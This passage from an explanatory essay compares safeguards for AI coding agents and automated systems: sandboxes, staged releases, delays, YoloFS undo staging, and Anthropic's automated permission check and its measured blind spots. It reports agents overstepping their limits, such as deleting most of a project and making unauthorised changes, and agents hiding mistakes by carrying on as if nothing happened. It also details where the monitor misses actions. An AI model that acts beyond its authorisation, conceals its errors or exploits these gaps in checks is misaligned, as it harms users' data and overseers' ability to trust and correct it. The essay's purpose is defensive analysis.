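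Narrow permissions are hard to set because someone has to know in advance what a job will need. In some of the reports, restricted environments, called sandboxes, blocked software builds and tests. People then turned the sandbox off altogether because they kept getting requests to run commands outside it. One user of the coding tool Cursor disabled its deletion protection so that an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

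YoloFS asks the user when a program first touches a file that no rule covers, and the answer can become a rule for later. In 112 routine tasks, users intervened an average of 0.4 times per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone, with about the same success rate. OpenAI's Codex, which uses a sandbox, also averaged 0.4, so a sandbox can reduce interventions by as much in routine tasks.

### Staged release and delays

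A staged release applies a change to a small part of a system before the rest. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers all at once, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. If it had sent the update to 1% of those computers first and waited, about 85,000 would have crashed. But a staged release also delays updates that the remaining customers may need. CrowdStrike's updates help computers recognise new attacks, so a customer who gets one a day late is exposed to those attacks for a day longer.

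Knight had copied its new code to the servers in stages, starting on July 27. But the code was for a stock exchange programme that did not begin until August 1, so no server handled the new orders before then, and the staging revealed nothing about how they would work. A useful staged release would have sent a few real orders through first and compared what entered the router with what left it. If each order had a one-in-eight chance of reaching the faulty server, the chance that at least one of the first 20 reached it would have been

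1 − (7/8)^20 ≈ 93%

A system can delay an action for a fixed time so that somebody can cancel it. Amazon's cloud service waits at least seven days before deleting an encryption key, because deleting the key makes any data encrypted with it permanently unreadable. The key stops working as soon as deletion is scheduled, so any program that still needs it fails during the wait, which gives the program's owner a reason to investigate.

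How long a delay has to be depends on how quickly people discover their errors, which varied widely in the earlier cases:

| Error | Time before someone tried to stop or reverse it | Cost of holding every such action that long |
|---|---|---|
| Mizuho's share order | 1 minute 25 seconds | Prices may move before a trade goes out |
| Hawaii's missile alert | About 5 minutes | People lose five minutes in which to find shelter |
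| Citigroup's basket | Nearly 14 minutes | Prices may move further |
| Citibank's Revlon payment | The next day | Lenders receive their interest a day late |

A one-day delay would have done little harm to the Revlon payment but would be unacceptable for a real missile alert. Even a long enough delay may fail, because people often discover an error through its effects. Citigroup's trader noticed the firm's exposure growing because the sales had begun. If the order had been on hold, the trader might have seen nothing wrong until the hold ended. Amazon's delay works better because something visibly fails while the deletion can still be reversed.

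Organisations can limit disruption by delaying only unusually large actions and allowing a faster route for urgent ones. But hurried staff will tend to call their work urgent, and if most actions take the faster route, the delay will provide very little protection.

### Undo

Undo lets people act first and correct mistakes later, so it takes less time than the other remedies when an action is right. But it is often unavailable when people need it. Among reports with a known outcome in the YoloFS study, 40% involved permanent loss of at least some data, 29% took substantial effort to repair and 31% were easy to fix. In 68% of the cases with a known reaction, the agent carried on as though nothing had happened, so relying on agents to report their own mistakes would be unwise.

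YoloFS provides undo by staging, which means keeping changes apart from the real files until the user accepts them:

1. When the agent changes a file, YoloFS puts the new version in a separate store and leaves the original alone. The agent sees the new version and works as usual.
2. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. The agent can go back to any earlier snapshot.
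3. At the end of the session, the user sees the combined changes and either commits them to the real files or discards them. The agent cannot commit its own work.

Zhong and colleagues tested this with 11 routine-looking tasks whose commands did hidden damage. In one, a program meant to check code for errors deleted two files. Claude Code alone let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks. With YoloFS, it detected and reversed the damage in eight.

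In the other three, the agent saw the changes but thought they were normal. For example, a deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and then deleted the original. YoloFS kept the original until the user decided whether to accept the deletion, and Zhong and colleagues count this as preventing harm. But the harm is prevented only if the user reads the list of changes and rejects the deletion, which the experiment did not test. Reading one list per session is still far less work than answering hundreds of prompts, and the list shows what happened rather than a command whose effects are uncertain. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so an unexpected deletion was much easier to spot than it would be among thousands of changed files.

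Undo cannot reverse a leak, and 17% of the 207 reports of confirmed harm or demonstrated attacks involved leaked secrets. YoloFS therefore asks before a program opens a protected file. It covers only files on the user's computer, so it would not have saved Grigorev's database, which was on a remote server. Staging also takes up storage, and colleagues have to wait before they can use the staged work.

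### An automated check in place of routine approvals

Anthropic has replaced most permission prompts in Claude Code with an automated check. By November 2026, this was the default mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). The agent can freely read files and edit those inside its project, but a second language model checks its other actions before they run. This model sees the user's messages and the proposed command but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive but mistaken explanation can't influence it.

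If the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, people have to approve actions again.

Anthropic ran the check on the same 1,053 dangerous commands that it had shown to its paid testers, most of whom approved them:

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
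| Check allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The check alone stopped 937 commands (89.0%), and the check and the testers together stopped 943 (89.6%). Asking a person about every command as well would have raised the catch rate by only 0.6 percentage points.

The testers stopped 14.6% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed, where their help was most needed. If their misses had been independent of the check's, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands it allowed, not six. Some dangers seem to be hard for both the testers and the check to catch, as with two human approvers.

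This calculation describes people who were clicking through prompts, so it does not show how much a careful reviewer would add. A reviewer who caught half of the 116 commands would raise the combined catch rate to 94.5%. Nobody has measured whether reviewers who see only a few important requests do that well.

The company also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This is weaker evidence for the check because users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, which would make manual approval look worse than it is.

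### Where the check fails

Clearly dangerous commands are the easiest test of a permission check. In *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), Ji, Li and colleagues instead gave Claude Code 128 ordinary requests that were easy to misinterpret, such as cancelling "my stale job" for a particular ticket when similar jobs belonged to other people. The agent attempted 253 changes, of which 142 went beyond what the user had authorised. The permission check let 115 of those 142 through.

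| Test | Unauthorised or dangerous actions | Share the check missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's tester study | 1,053 | 11% |
| Real cases at Anthropic in which an agent went too far | 52 | 17% |
| Ambiguous requests, all actions | 142 | 81.0% |
| Ambiguous requests, only actions the check examined | 91 | 70.3% |

These figures are compatible because the actions were different. A command that deletes every file on a computer is obviously dangerous, but a command that cancels a colleague's job looks exactly like one that cancels the user's own, and the check had no access to the records showing who owned each job. Anthropic found a related problem in most of the misses it examined from its 52 real cases, where the check had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to.

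Another 51 of the 115 misses were edits to files inside the project, which the check does not examine. The test setup probably made these edits more common than usual. The agent often could not find the normal command for the job, so it edited the file where the simulation kept its records. But real projects also keep important settings in files, so the gap exists outside the test.

The check also blocked 22 of the 69 authorised actions it examined, or 31.9%. Thirteen of the 22 were service restarts, often on production systems, which serve real customers. An engineer restarting a failing service has little time to contest a block. In Anthropic's own sample of 10,000 everyday actions, the check wrongly blocked only 0.4%, but few everyday actions are urgent repairs to a live system.

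Ji and colleagues tested the version of the check in use in April 2026, with one model and simulated systems. The test included no human approvers, so it cannot show that people would have done better. Anthropic has since given the check more information, such as whether a command would discard unsaved work, and nobody has repeated the test. When a request is ambiguous, a user has the advantage of knowing which job they meant, so the agent would learn more by asking "Which of these four jobs is yours?" than by asking permission to run a cancellation command.

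Some commands do more than anyone can tell by reading them. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a user who told an agent to run a deployment tool. The automated check allowed it because the user had asked for it, but the tool also overwrote the program's source code. The paper proposes running the command in a sandbox first and giving the approving model a short report of its effects. With this report, the model had enough evidence to block the tool, and the agent then copied the files safely another way. The sandbox added about half a second to each command that it allowed. A trial run works only for effects that the sandbox can reproduce, so it cannot test sending a real payment.

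Anthropic still advises users to review major production changes themselves, and its engineers write that the check is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". This advice is consistent with the testers' poor results if the review is a separate task with enough time and evidence. A person who reviews the change as one more prompt among hundreds will probably add as little as the testers did.

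### Can designers decide everything in advance?

People who design a limit have time to think, test it and ask colleagues to find its faults, while an approver often has a few seconds to decide and other requests waiting. One careful decision about a limit also covers thousands of later actions. On this view, an organisation should decide what to allow when it designs the system, because it is too late to leave that decision to the person at the keyboard.

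The usual reply is that designers cannot foresee every case. Zhong and colleagues concluded from their 290 reports that fixed rules suit agents badly, because different tasks need different files. Knight's rules, by contrast, were too specific. In October 2011 the firm lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk kept using test data from a weekend exercise. It fixed that system and added a check of the test data to a list, but did not look for other ways its software might send mistaken orders. Ten months later, it lost 60 times as much because of a different fault.

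Designers need less foresight when they limit results instead of causes. A cap on Knight's total position would have stopped any fault from making the firm buy too much, even if nobody had predicted that an abandoned function would start running again. Likewise, designers can protect a file without listing every command that could delete it.

Limits on the size of a result don't catch errors of ordinary size. The missile strike on the school in Minab was no larger than a strike on a real military target, and a payment to the wrong person can be for a normal amount. Only information about the particular case can expose such errors, so a person has to examine it or a system has to check it against a separate source of data. Designers can't judge each case in advance, but they can decide which cases a person reviews and what that person sees.

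### Where to spend human attention

A person's attention should go to actions whose harm would be large and hard to reverse. Let *p* be the chance that an action is wrong, *c* the reviewer's catch rate, *H* the harm that would remain after any undo, and *t* the cost of a review, including delays and good actions refused. Review is worthwhile if

*p* × *c* × *H* > *t*

Suppose one action in 1,000 is wrong and each review costs $2 of a reviewer's time. If the reviewer catches 50% of wrong actions, review is worth its cost when the remaining harm, *H*, would exceed $4,000. If the reviewer is tired and catches only 5%, the threshold rises to $40,000. Sending a reviewer more requests can therefore make each review less worthwhile, because the reviewer tires. A good undo reduces *H*, which makes many reviews unnecessary.

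In practice nobody can calculate these numbers for every command, but a rough sorting is possible:

| | Small harm | Large harm |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo | Let it run and keep a record | Stage it, and have a person review the result once before it takes effect |
| Hard to undo | Use narrow permissions and an automated check | Use hard limits and a delay if time allows, then ask a person who has the evidence and few other requests |

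The system should sort actions by their effect, not their name. Terraform's destroy command can belong in the top left or the bottom right of the table, depending on what it deletes. If the system cannot determine which, it should treat the command as hard to undo, because that only adds a short review, while wrongly treating it as easy to undo could result in the loss of a database.

Urgent actions with large, irreversible effects, such as missile alerts, are the hardest to safeguard because they leave little time for a delay or a review. The organisation has to put most of the safeguards in place beforehand, for example by separating the drill from the live system and having a correction ready to send.
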